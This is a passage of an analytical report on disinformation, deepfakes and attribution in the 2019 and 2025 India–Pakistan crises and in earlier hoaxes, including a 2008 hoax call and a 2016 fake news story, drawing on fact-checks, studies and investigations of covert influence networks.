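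To ensure they could still retaliate, many of the vulnerable teams also handed launch authority to lower commanders or automatic systems. One team told its commanders to launch if the neighbour used nuclear weapons or if anybody successfully attacked the team's command network. An order like that leaves attribution to an officer who has just lost contact with the capital. If a third party had cut the network, the officer would probably have retaliated against the neighbour, and nobody could have stopped the launch.

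Hedgecock and Sukin's surveys and the wargame all presented the attack as a fact, and none used a deepfake. They offer evidence about how people respond and, to some extent, how they assign blame, but not about whether a cabinet would believe a forged video.

### The 2008 call and the 2016 nuclear warning

Real hoaxes provide evidence about whether leaders believe false messages. In November 2008, for example, a false call reached President Zardari of Pakistan. He believed it, and the caller's false identity determined who was blamed. Armed air patrols followed, and the tension took about a day to ease.

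It is unclear how close the call brought India and Pakistan to war. After the attack on Mumbai, Pakistan's leaders already had good reason to expect an Indian strike, so Pakistan might have gone on some kind of alert even without the call. The patrols were a precaution, and there is no public evidence that anyone ordered an attack.

The alert was dangerous mainly because of how it could have looked from India. Although the call was fake, the fighters carried live ammunition. An Indian commander who saw them could reasonably have prepared for an attack, which would have given Pakistan real evidence that the original threat was true. Exposing the hoax would then not have been enough to calm either side. A hoax can cause the first misreading in what Schneider calls inadvertent escalation, in which conventional fighting leads to nuclear use that neither side intended, usually because one side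 misreads the other's moves.

The second case began in December 2016, when a website called AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered, also on Twitter, that the story was entirely false.

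A minute's checking would have exposed the AWD News story as false. It attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office seven months earlier, and its headline contained a grammatical mistake. A language model would have corrected the grammar, though perhaps not the name. In 2018 Reuters linked AWD News to an Iranian propaganda operation, so neither country in the quarrel seems to have been behind the story. That identification came too late to affect the incident, which the Israeli denial had already ended. Mukherjee's denial similarly helped to calm the crisis in 2008.

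Asif's warning was less of a near miss than the 2008 call. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis, they are thousands of kilometres apart, and neither is known to have moved any forces. The case is worrying because Asif, the minister responsible for the armed forces of a nuclear state, publicly answered an invented nuclear threat by referring to his own country's arsenal.

The two hoaxes fit the columns of the table. The one in a crisis led to armed aircraft being sent up, while the one in a calm period led to an angry message. But two cases cannot establish a pattern, and neither involved AI. Neither is a good example of misattribution leading to danger, because in both, officials believed a false threat and the argument over who had made it came later.

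### Lin's warning and the record of restraint

Herb Lin thinks AI makes such episodes more likely and harder to contain, partly because it overloads analysts and leaves less time for decisions. *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt from his 2026 article, adds that fake material shapes the first assessments and crisis briefings, often more than traditional intelligence does. A false report of an unlikely event can therefore prompt a decision with enormous consequences. In terms of the chain, Lin expects AI to make reach, belief and delay all more likely.

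Lin's evidence is a set of scenarios, which according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. The Korean scenario has some support in law, since Schneider notes that a 2022 North Korean statute threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". Under such a rule, a convincing fake could matter a great deal, because leaders would be acting on a judgement about an attack that had not yet happened.

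The sceptics start from what states have done. Schneider describes research on wargames, public opinion, large collections of cyber incidents, and hacking during conventional wars, none of which links cyber operations to more violent crises. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports the same result for peacetime and armed conflicts. An article in War on the Rocks groups the explanations under states' wider strategy, how they operate in cyberspace, and the limits of cyber weapons. For example, a state may hold back because it fears retaliation.

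This is strong evidence about the conditions it covers. Suppose researchers examined 500 hostile operations and found that none had led to an armed response. If each operation had the invented calm-period chance of 1 in 2,200 of leading to one, that record would occur about 80 percent of the time. If all 500 had taken place in crises, at a rate of 1 in 42, it would be almost impossible. But if only ten had, all ten would pass without an armed response about 79 percent of the time. A long history of restraint can therefore rule out a high risk in ordinary years but still be weak evidence about the risk in the worst week of a crisis.

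Healey and Jervis (2020) make a similar point without numbers, arguing that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on relations between states at the time. In the relatively peaceful decades since 1991, these capabilities have worked as a pressure valve, giving leaders nonlethal options. Healey and Jervis warn that the risks can change, perhaps quickly, when conditions do. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes how a state in a crisis might find its adversary's spies inside its networks, mistake the spying for preparation for an attack, and strike first.

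Another difficulty for the sceptics is that they mostly study attacks on computers, while Lin writes about attacks on judgement. Schneider, who doubts many claims about cyber escalation, thinks the most dangerous attacks are those that undermine trust in data and so degrade decisions. She also gives a reason for optimism, which is that modern warning systems draw on so many satellites, aircraft and ground stations that corrupting one or a few would do little to distort the overall picture.

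That protection works better against some fakes than others. If a forged video shows tanks crossing the Line of Control, satellite images and reports from border posts can contradict it. They cannot contradict a forged recording of a general saying the tanks will cross tomorrow, because they show where forces are, not what commanders intend. Lin's argument is therefore most convincing for fakes about intentions that appear during a crisis between states with little warning time. The sceptics have the better case for everyday propaganda between rivals.

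A government's own AI software could also cause a wrong attribution, if officials rely on it to summarise intelligence and estimate an adversary's intentions. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into an American nuclear command computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to see the mistake. A system that reads social media could fail similarly, by counting forty copies of one forged speech as forty reports that the rival is preparing for war. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, but a leader who receives a confident summary may not ask where it came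 from. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also raises concern about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

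## The 2019 India–Pakistan crisis, before generative AI

In February 2019 India and Pakistan sent their air forces across the Line of Control while false pictures circulated and covert networks operated in both countries. Generative AI played almost no part, so the crisis is a baseline for what can go wrong without it.

### From Pulwama to the pilot's return

On 14 February a young man from Pulwama, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, drove a vehicle full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police and killed at least 40 of them. Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM), a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack within hours. India held Pakistan responsible, but Pakistan denied any role and hinted at a false flag. Yusuf and Zeb write that the convoy travelled without security cover despite at least eleven intelligence alerts, but this is better evidence of negligence than of a plot. Yusuf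 was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so he is not a neutral source.

India was less than two months from a general election, and Narendra Modi's government promised retaliation. In the early hours of 26 February, twelve Indian jets bombed what India called a JeM training camp at Balakot, in northwestern Pakistan. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an Indian account of the crisis, Sood (2026) notes that officials described the camp as a "non-military terrorist target". Because India struck the group that had claimed the bombing, it did not have to prove that Pakistan's government had ordered the attack. But Balakot lies outside disputed Kashmir, and India had not struck that far into Pakistan since the 1971 war.

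Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight to see what the bombs had hit. On 27 February their aircraft crossed the Line of Control. According to Yusuf and Zeb, the plan was to pick out targets and drop weapons about 500 yards away from them, to show that Pakistan could have destroyed the targets. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman. Prime Minister Imran Khan announced the next day that Pakistan would release him, and Varthaman returned to India on the evening of 1 March.

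### What fact-checkers could settle

Most of the false pictures were real pictures of something else. Alt News (2019) traced the first five in this table, and VOA reported the sixth.

| Presented as | What it was | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Indian jets on their way to Balakot | Pakistani F-16s dropping flares, on YouTube since 2017 | Several Indian television channels |
| A gunsight view of the strike | A clip from the video game Arma 2 | An Indian news outlet and social media users |
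| Ruins left by the strike | Balakot after the 2005 earthquake | Indian social media users |
| An Indian jet shot down by Pakistan | A 2015 crash in the Indian state of Odisha | Dawn and Iran's Press TV |
| A second captured Indian pilot | A pilot hurt in an air show rehearsal in Bengaluru on 19 February | Pakistani accounts; one page's post had over 18,000 shares |
| The president of India's ruling party agreeing that "for election, we need a war" | Audio spliced together from old interviews | A Facebook user; 2.5 million people saw it |

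Trushar Barot, who led Facebook's work against disinformation in India, said he had never seen so much fake content about one story, according to SBS's *As India votes, false posts and hate speech leave Facebook perplexed*. By 8 March, the news agency AFP had published more than 30 fact-checks on the crisis.

The fact-checkers exposed the fakes by finding the original material. A search for "Islamabad paf fly past flares" or a reverse image search was often enough, because the fakes reused material that was already online. Even the spliced recording was made from existing recordings. This method would fail against a clip that an AI model had generated from scratch.

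Even when fact-checkers could show that a picture was false, the claim it illustrated might still be true. Dawn used the Odisha photograph with a report that Pakistan had shot down two Indian aircraft, and Pakistan really had shot down at least one.

They could not settle other disputes. *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (Tyagi, Field and colleagues, 2020) gives the two official accounts of the Balakot strike. Indian officials said their jets had hit a camp 70 kilometres beyond the Line of Control and killed more than 200 militants. Pakistani officials said the bombs had landed on empty ground five or six kilometres beyond it. Yusuf and Zeb say satellite images showed damage to little more than vegetation. Such images are better evidence of what happened to buildings than of who was inside them.

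The two sides also disagree about which aircraft were lost. Yusuf and Zeb, relying on a Pakistani journalist, write that a missile damaged a second Indian jet, which later crashed at its base. Sood mentions only the MiG-21. India says it shot down a Pakistani F-16. Yusuf and Zeb call this false, but NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported it as fact when covering a 2023 memoir. Settling either claim would require wreckage or a count of the aircraft, and the air forces control both.

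Television channels and politicians published most of this material under their own names, so nobody had to investigate who was behind it. Calls for war were just as open. Tyagi and colleagues collected 2.5 million tweets from 14 February to 4 March. They picked a few hashtags that clearly favoured peace or aggression, scored other hashtags by how often they appeared alongside those, and averaged the scores for each user. By this measure, politicians from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) called for escalation more than politicians from other parties did.

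The method is rough. On a sample that two people had labelled by hand, its labels for peace or aggression matched theirs 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In 24 percent of cases it labelled calls for peace as aggression or the reverse, so the comparison between parties is only suggestive. The comparison matches what journalists reported about the crisis, however. If it is right, some of the pressure on India's leaders was public and came from their own side.

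### The nuclear scare

In his memoir *Never Give an Inch*, Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, describes being woken in Hanoi on the night of 27–28 February. The Wire (2023) quotes him as writing that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike, and said India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to do nothing. He then reached General Qamar Javed Bajwa, Pakistan's army chief, who denied this but believed India was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pompeo writes that it took American officials "a few hours" to convince each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war.

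In his account, Pompeo refers to his Indian counterpart as "him", but India's foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj, so it is unclear who phoned. India's foreign ministry had not commented when The Wire reported the claim. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, took part in the same calls but was less alarmed. He wrote that the crisis passed "perhaps because, in substance, there never really had been one", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper.

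Indian and Pakistani accounts show what each side could have misread. On 27 February Pakistan convened its National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear weapons, and its military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Sood writes that, the same day, Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to say that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Sood notes that the Prithvi missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, but that by 2019 the shortest-range version carried only conventional ones.

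India seems to have threatened a missile attack. Ajay Bisaria, then its high commissioner in Islamabad, later said that Pakistan had credible information about nine missiles ready for launch, though India publicly denied any such deployment at the time. Yusuf and Zeb say Pakistani leaders took the threat seriously but did not think India was about to fit nuclear warheads to its missiles. They find no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing its own nuclear warheads.

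This is hard to reconcile with what Bajwa told the Americans. He may have feared the worst while his colleagues did not, or he may have overstated the danger so that Washington would restrain India. Sood thinks Pompeo may be exaggerating and notes that officials on both sides got American attention by raising nuclear fears. Yusuf has reason to make Pakistan's leaders look calm. Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis* judges that the nuclear risk stayed extremely low, even though the fighting went further than in earlier crises of the nuclear era.

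These accounts mention intelligence reports, missile movements and official statements, but none traces the scare to anything online. This doesn't rule out an online source, because nobody has published the intelligence, and an analyst who had taken a rumour from social media might not have said so. Still, the known causes are enough to explain the fear without a forged post.

Online falsehoods could also have affected the crisis indirectly, by limiting leaders' options. Yusuf and Zeb argue that India's government and media built a fictitious story of victory, which made Modi feel he had to come out on top. They also say the exaggerations helped Pakistan's leaders, who could point to Indian lies when people at home demanded more action. The same story may therefore have pushed India towards escalation and Pakistan away from it. Disputed facts had already helped Pakistan avoid escalation in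 2016, when it denied that Indian soldiers had raided its side of the Line of Control and so had nothing to avenge.

### The networks exposed later

Investigators identified several covert networks only after the crisis was over. The table gives their size and the party they named.

| Network | Size | Named operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani pages (Facebook, April 2019) | 103 Pages, groups and accounts; 2.8 million followers; $1,100 in ads | Employees of ISPR, the Pakistani military's public relations wing |
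| Indian opposition pages (Facebook, April 2019) | 687 Pages and accounts; 206,000 followers; $39,000 in ads | People associated with the Congress party's IT cell |
| Indian pro-government pages (Facebook, April 2019) | 15 Pages, groups and accounts; 2.6 million followers; $70,000 in ads | People associated with Silver Touch, an IT firm |
| Indian Chronicles (EU DisinfoLab, December 2020) | More than 750 fake media outlets and 550 web domains | Srivastava Group, an Indian business group |
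| Pro-Indian Army accounts (Twitter, August 2022) | 1,198 accounts | None; "presumptive" origin in India |

In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Spam From India and Pakistan*, Gleicher (2019) announced the three Facebook removals on 1 April, a month after the pilot's return. The Pakistani pages had posed as military fan clubs, news outlets and Kashmiri community groups. Bengali and Sahi (2019) report in *Facebook removes fake accounts tied to Indian political parties, Pakistan's military* that during the crisis the pages mocked India's air force and praised Pakistan's "big heart" for releasing Varthaman.

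Facebook described the accounts as "linked to employees of the ISPR" but did not attribute them to ISPR itself. A Facebook employee involved in the removals told Bengali and Sahi that the company was not claiming that ISPR had directed its employees to spread false information. Pakistani security sources denied that ISPR controlled the accounts at all, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Blocked Facebook accounts not controlled by ISPR* (2019).

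DFRLab concluded that the pages had further inflamed feelings between the two countries, but its figures suggest the effect was modest. Many posts drew only a few reactions. One of the more popular posts on the biggest page drew about 1,600 reactions, equal to 0.1 percent of the page's 1.6 million followers.

The clearest link between a covert network and false footage from the crisis is on the Indian side. Silver Touch, which had developed Modi's official app, was behind the Facebook page The India Eye. The page posted the old film of Pakistani F-16s as the Balakot strike and drew more than 225,000 views, according to Synergia Foundation's *Rise of Fake News at a tense time*. But television channels were showing the same film, so the page probably changed little. The two Indian networks mostly posted about domestic politics before the election.

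Indian Chronicles was a much older operation. Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020), of the European non-profit EU DisinfoLab, found that it had run since 2005, mainly to discredit Pakistan among Indian readers and in Brussels and Geneva. It took over the names of at least ten defunct organisations accredited to the UN, including one for the canned food industry, which then sent students to speak about Pakistan. It listed a dead law professor, Louis Sohn, as attending events. The Indian news agency ANI repackaged the operation's articles for a large audience.

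The investigators connected the operation to the Srivastava Group largely through web domain records, such as an email address used to register many of the sites. These records are solid technical evidence of a common operator, but they do not show that the Indian state was involved. Scroll.in (2020) noted that the investigators had found no ties to the Indian government. India's foreign ministry denied practising disinformation, and ANI's editor blamed "Pakistan & its proxies" for the accusation.

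*India's Silent War* (Ali, 2025), written by the research director of an Islamabad institute, presents the investigation as a report on India's use of spying networks. It turns a finding against a business group into an accusation against a state, without any new evidence.

The Twitter network shows the opposite problem. It could have had little to do with the February crisis, since its accounts posted mostly between June 2019 and January 2022, according to The Strategist's *Inauthentic accounts increasingly shaping South Asian social media* (2022). The accounts praised the Indian Army and claimed to belong to proud Kashmiris and soldiers' relatives. Neither Twitter nor the Stanford Internet Observatory named an operator.

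Companies had better evidence than they published. Facebook's investigators traced similar accounts on its service to the army's Chinar Corps and had location data that led to one of the corps's buildings in Srinagar. One employee called the case "open-and-shut", according to The Wire's summary of The Washington Post's investigation. *My Heart Returns to Kashmir* (Colaianni, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2024) infers from later disclosures by Twitter's former head of trust and safety that the company seems to have kept quiet because it feared for its employees' safety. The paper also reports signs that the network had come back. The strongest evidence against a state body was the last to become public, more than four years after the crisis.

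### Where the chain broke

The 2019 fakes reached an enormous audience, completing at least the first of the five steps from a fake to an armed response. Some politicians seem to have believed them, including a member of Pakistan's National Assembly who shared a doctored clip of an Indian jet being destroyed. But there is no public evidence that anyone with authority over the armed forces acted on a fake.

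The fakes were not needed to establish blame either, because JeM had claimed the bombing and both governments announced their own air operations. India was responding to a real bombing, and Pakistan to India's airstrike. The spliced recording would have turned listeners against India's ruling party, but it would not have given India a reason to bomb Pakistan.

Correction was the weakest protection. The video-game clip appeared on Facebook on 26 February, Pakistan retaliated on the 27th, and ARY News' *Viral video of Indian warplanes striking targets in Pakistan* (2019) carried AFP's correction on the 28th. If Pakistan's leaders had believed the clip and chosen their targets accordingly, the correction would have come a day late. The attributions of the covert networks came at least a month late.

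The nuclear scare came closer to provoking a response than any online fake. If Pompeo is right, a false report reached the leaders of both countries, they believed it, and India was considering how to respond. The report also left no doubt about whom to blame, because it was about the rival's own weapons. Khan tried to telephone Modi, but the Indian side told him to pass any urgent message through Bisaria, and the two prime ministers did not speak. The Americans, who could reach both sides, corrected the mistake within hours.

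## The 2025 India–Pakistan crisis

By the next serious crisis, six years later, generative AI was in everyday use. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and in May the two countries fought for four days. People on both sides passed off old footage as new, as they had in 2019, but they could now also use AI to make a general appear to say things he had never said.

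### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, reconstructed the fighting in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). McClafferty (2026) also interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a study for the British think tank BASIC.

The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba (LeT), claimed the Pahalgam attack and later withdrew the claim. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which has divided the region's rivers between the two countries since 1960. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir in what it called Operation Sindoor. Pakistan says it shot down six Indian jets that night, and Clary found evidence for up to four.

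Over the next two nights the countries attacked each other with drones for the first time. On the night of 9–10 May India struck at least eleven sites, mostly military bases, and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. The two armies' operations chiefs agreed to a ceasefire by hotline on the afternoon of 10 May, after American officials had spoken to both governments.

| Indian date | Main events | False claims in circulation |
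|---|---|---|
| 22–24 April | Pahalgam attack; India suspends the water treaty | AI-made pictures of the attack |
| 28 April–6 May | Firing along the Line of Control | Forged Indian military papers; a fake Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" |
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites and loses aircraft | Old crash photographs as a downed Indian Rafale; a coup in Pakistan |
| 8 May | Drone attacks on both countries | Karachi's port "in ashes"; Pakistan's military spokesman admitting losses |
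| 9 May | More drones; the US vice president calls Modi | A post from the port's own account reporting heavy damage |
| 10 May | Strikes on air bases; ceasefire | Indian missiles landing on India's own city of Amritsar |
| 12 May | Ceasefire holds | A radiation leak in Pakistan |

The Karachi port story grew from an unsupported claim. At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X said the whole port had been destroyed, and two million people saw the post in four days. Other users added images, including footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels then reported the story, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). Kiren Rijiju, a minister in Modi's government, shared a version illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 naval exercise.

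The next day, the port's own X account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port says someone had hacked the account. If so, the hacker didn't need AI, because a post from the port's real account was probably more convincing than a deepfake.

### What researchers counted

ISD studied posts on X from 6 to 11 May. Its researchers collected false claims from news reports, official statements and Community Notes (user-written corrections shown under posts), then looked for the posts with the most engagement. This is a good way to find the fakes that spread furthest, but it cannot show how common each kind was.

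For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington collected 1,200 posts from several platforms, using English, Hindi and Urdu keywords drawn from fact-checkers' reports. Of the 437 posts on X that they examined more closely, 179 came from verified accounts and only 73, or about 17 percent, carried a Community Note.

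Khan and colleagues wrote the third study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. It covers X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky from May to December 2025, and counts about 1,100 posts. That total includes hate speech as well as false claims, so it is not comparable with the Washington study's count of 1,200 posts.

Most of the posts in the Pakistani study came from Indian accounts. This may reflect the true balance, since India has far more social media users, but the Washington centre supplied the Indian data, so the two studies are not independent. Both also leave out private messages. Fact-checkers at Soch Fact Check in Pakistan received the fake of the military spokesman through WhatsApp, so neither study could have counted that copy.

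Khan, Raj and Khan found that recycled footage was the leading technique on both sides, ahead of AI-made material, with clips from Gaza, Ukraine and Indonesia presented as strikes in South Asia. They did not publish a count for each type, so this ranking rests on their reading of the posts. Other misleading clips came from video games. On 8 May an official Pakistani government account posted a montage containing a clip from Arma 3, a later version of the game whose footage an Indian outlet had mistaken for the 2019 Balakot strike. The montage drew 2.4 million views, and a Community Note took more than 20 hours to appear.

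The most-viewed item in these studies was nonetheless AI-made, a picture supposedly showing the Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins after an Indian strike. One copy had 9.6 million views and no Community Note. The most-viewed recycled clip that ISD reports, of the Philadelphia crash, had 2.9 million views. Searching for an original could not have exposed the AI-made picture, but people in Rawalpindi could have checked it against the stadium itself.

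Much of the other AI material was propaganda not presented as evidence. Khan and colleagues describe heroic portraits of Modi, Pakistani pilots in fictional battles, and sexualised clips of Indian women as captives. The clips drew on a rumour, rejected by officials in both countries, that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh. Few viewers would have mistaken the clips for news footage, but the clips kept the rumour circulating.

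### The fake confession of Pakistan's military spokesman

Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry runs ISPR, the Pakistani military's public relations wing, and gave its briefings during the fighting. The deepfake shows him at a podium, saying in English, "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty," and then continuing in Urdu, according to The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India*. The JF-17 is a fighter that Pakistan developed with China.

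Somebody had laid an artificial voice over real footage. Alam (2025), in *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?*, traced the footage to December 2024. The Express Tribune, in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*, suggested that it came from the press conference Chaudhry gave on 8 May. The older date is more likely, since ISD also dates the footage to 2024. The 8 May press conference would still have made the fake more believable, because viewers knew that Chaudhry had just spoken.

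The video spread in India on 8 May, though The News Minute dates its first appearance to the night before. It reached prime-time television debates. Sudarshan News, a Hindi channel, shared it, and Alt News found that several outlets published stories based on it and then deleted them. One user who posted the clip put the two JF-17s at the top of a running tally of Pakistani losses. Anyone who copied the tally would have spread the false figure without the video, and might never have seen a later correction of the video.

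An account that tracks military footage warned on 8 May that the clip of Pakistan admitting to losing two fighter jets seemed to be AI-altered. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) at 1:15 p.m. on 9 May. Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had confirmed the finding to BOOM. A detection program used by Soch Fact Check also flagged the audio as fake. BOOM and Alt News are Indian, and the fake favoured India, so their verdict is better evidence than a Pakistani denial, which Pakistan would have issued whether or not the confession was real.

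The correction came about half a day before India attacked the air bases. It was quicker than some corrections in 2019, but it did not reach every copy of the video. By 14 May the two most popular copies on X, both from verified accounts, had about 825,000 and 365,000 views and no Community Notes. X handled the fake Trump, which appeared on 1 May, much better. One copy had a note within a day, and every identical copy carried a "manipulated media" label. ISD thinks Chaudhry's lower profile may have made his fake harder for users and software to judge. If so, the same problem would arise with most of the officers who matter in a regional war.

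The studies describe who shared the video, but nobody seems to have publicly identified who made it. One hint is that the fake Chaudhry refers to "Operation Sindoor", India's name for the campaign. Clary notes that neither country much uses the other's name for it, so a Pakistani general would probably have avoided the term. The scriptwriter may have been Indian, or may have taken the name from the international press.

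Another possible clue is that, on the same day, a covert pro-Indian network began claiming that Indian air defences had shot down two JF-17s. The matching number does not show that the network made the video, since the network and the video's maker could both have taken it from the same Indian reports. Investigators can tell whether the clip is fake, but they cannot yet say what tool produced it, who first posted it or whether anybody ordered it.

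### Hidden Charkha and Khyber Defender

*Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia*, by the cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes two covert networks that were active throughout the crisis. The pro-Indian network, which the company calls Hidden Charkha, had more than 900 fake accounts and dates from 2021 or earlier. The pro-Pakistani network, which it calls Khyber Defender, had more than 300 and dates from 2020 or earlier.

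Hidden Charkha's accounts used AI-generated faces, some partly covered by veils or the corner of a building to hide that they were artificial. A few accounts posed as fact-checkers. The accounts mostly posted between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Indian time, with a pause for lunch. Recorded Future concluded that the operators were probably in India's time zone but could not name them.

Posting hours are weak evidence of whether India or Pakistan ran the network, because the two countries' clocks differ by only half an hour. The network's history is more useful. For years it praised Indian manufacturing and accused Canada of sheltering Sikh separatists, so a Pakistani agency that wanted to frame India would have had to spend those years promoting India's interests.

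Khyber Defender was easier to attribute. Many of its graphics bore the logo of Team 64, a company and activist group in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, and some accounts said they posted on its behalf. Recorded Future attributed the content to Team 64 with high confidence. A forger could copy a logo, but Team 64 also used its graphics to thank the network's "Cyber Warriors" and boast of pushing hashtags into Pakistan's top trends.

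Recorded Future calls both networks state-aligned because their messages closely followed government policy, but it could not establish that either government supervised them, and it thinks patriotism was the likely motive. Khyber Defender's campaign for higher wheat prices to help farmers gives some support to this caution. Pakistan's government decided in February 2025 to abolish minimum support prices, and a network under its close control would be unlikely to campaign against its policy. But Khyber Defender also praised Imran Khan while he was prime minister and attacked him after he fell from power in 2022, as a contractor hoping for official favour might.

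The networks also passed on other people's forgeries. From 28 April, Khyber Defender circulated supposed leaks from the Indian military about desertions and badly stored BrahMos missiles. One document contained a complaint about "Israeli Troops" operating Indian air force equipment. An anonymous pro-Pakistani account had posted at least one of the documents first, so the attribution to Team 64 does not establish who forged them.

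At their peak the two networks produced more than 1,000 posts a day, but few real users responded. People who posted under their own names had a much bigger audience. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with more than 460,000 followers on X, told its followers: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." On the night of 12 May, around midnight, it and several other well-known accounts posted near-identical claims of a radiation emergency in Pakistan. Khan, Raj and Khan consider this coordinated, and the timing supports this view. But the accounts did not hide who they were, so their campaign does not meet the definition of an influence operation and posed no attribution problem.

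### The argument over who attacked Pahalgam

The most important attribution question in 2025 was who carried out the massacre, and two networks assigned blame before they could have investigated it. Hidden Charkha was blaming Pakistan within two hours of the attack. Khyber Defender's accounts began posting the hashtag #indianfalseflag at 8:43 p.m. Karachi time the same day.

On 24 April, Pakistan's government called the attack a false flag. Its supporters compared the attack with the Pulwama bombing of 2019 and claimed that both had helped Modi politically. They also noted that the Resistance Front had withdrawn its claim of responsibility, blaming a "cyber intrusion" by Indian intelligence. The withdrawal is weak evidence of a false flag, because a group that feared the consequences of its own claim would have issued the same statement. The Telegram channel that carried the withdrawal later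 published papers, purportedly from India's foreign intelligence agency, RAW, that described India planning the attack. Recorded Future judges that the papers are probably fake.

India made little of its evidence public. Clary observes that most governments accepted its conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants, which is the prior in the odds calculation. That record was a reasonable basis for judging who had probably sheltered the attackers, but it could not establish whether anyone in Pakistan's government had ordered this attack. India's targets on 7 May included places with long-standing links to LeT and Jaish-e-Mohammed, so it could present the strikes as punishment of the militants, but Pakistan treated them as an attack on the state.

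Pakistan proposed a neutral investigation on 26 April, and India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that they distrusted such offers because India had handed over evidence after the 2008 Mumbai attack and Pakistan had done little with it. Pakistanis took the refusal as a sign that India did not want outsiders to check its claims. Several Pakistani diplomats, officers and academics whom McClafferty interviewed long after the crisis still thought India might stage or exaggerate terrorist attacks. The suspicion therefore does not depend on the fake accounts that repeat it.

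In RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, Sameer Patil, an analyst at an Indian think tank, notes that many cyberattacks on India after Pahalgam came from Bangladesh, Indonesia and Morocco, and calls this a likely attempt to keep blame off Pakistan. That is possible, but sympathisers in those countries could also have acted on their own. If attacks from other countries count as evidence against Pakistan, as attacks from Pakistan do, then no attack's location could count in Pakistan's favour.

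Indian television also blamed Pakistan for things that had not happened. Aaj Tak, ABP News and other channels reported that terrorists from Pakistan had carried out a suicide bombing in Rajouri, near the Line of Control. Indian authorities did not confirm any such attack. Other channels reported that Indian forces had killed a Pakistani terrorist named Qari Mohammad Iqbal. He was a 46-year-old local teacher who had died in the cross-border shelling, and the police in Poonch called the reports baseless.

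The Rajouri story closely resembles the hypothetical shrine video used earlier to show how a fake could lead to an airstrike. It reached many people in the middle of a crisis and blamed the rival. It had no known military effect, probably in part because India's army and police could check for themselves whether a bomb had gone off in Rajouri.

### Blocked accounts and mistaken chatbots

Both governments tried to control what their citizens could see. X blocked access in India to thousands of Pakistani accounts, and India also blocked many Pakistani news channels. Pakistan instead restored access to X on 7 May, after banning it for many months. Indian and Pakistani media agreed that it did so to let Pakistanis answer India's account of the conflict.

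The Indian blocks made some deepfakes harder to expose. Nivedita Niranjankumar, the news editor of BOOM, told The News Minute that some fakes could be recognized by how the speakers talked. Most Indian viewers could not notice, because they had rarely heard Pakistan's leaders speak. The blocks also kept out many Pakistanis who would have pointed out the mistake.

Platforms removed material unevenly. When Khan and colleagues published their study, every X post they had documented from April and May 2025 was still online, while TikTok had removed most of the videos in their collection and Meta had removed a large part. On YouTube and Facebook, posts by established Indian news channels, which had the largest audiences, stayed up, while posts by individuals were more likely to disappear after complaints.

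Many users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether claims were true. BOOM documented at least six cases in which it gave misleading or false answers. In one, Grok misidentified the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in a photograph as Jyoti Malhotra, a YouTuber whom police had arrested on suspicion of spying for Pakistan. It also said that two altered photographs, which appeared to show Malhotra with Rahul Gandhi, the leader of India's opposition, were genuine.

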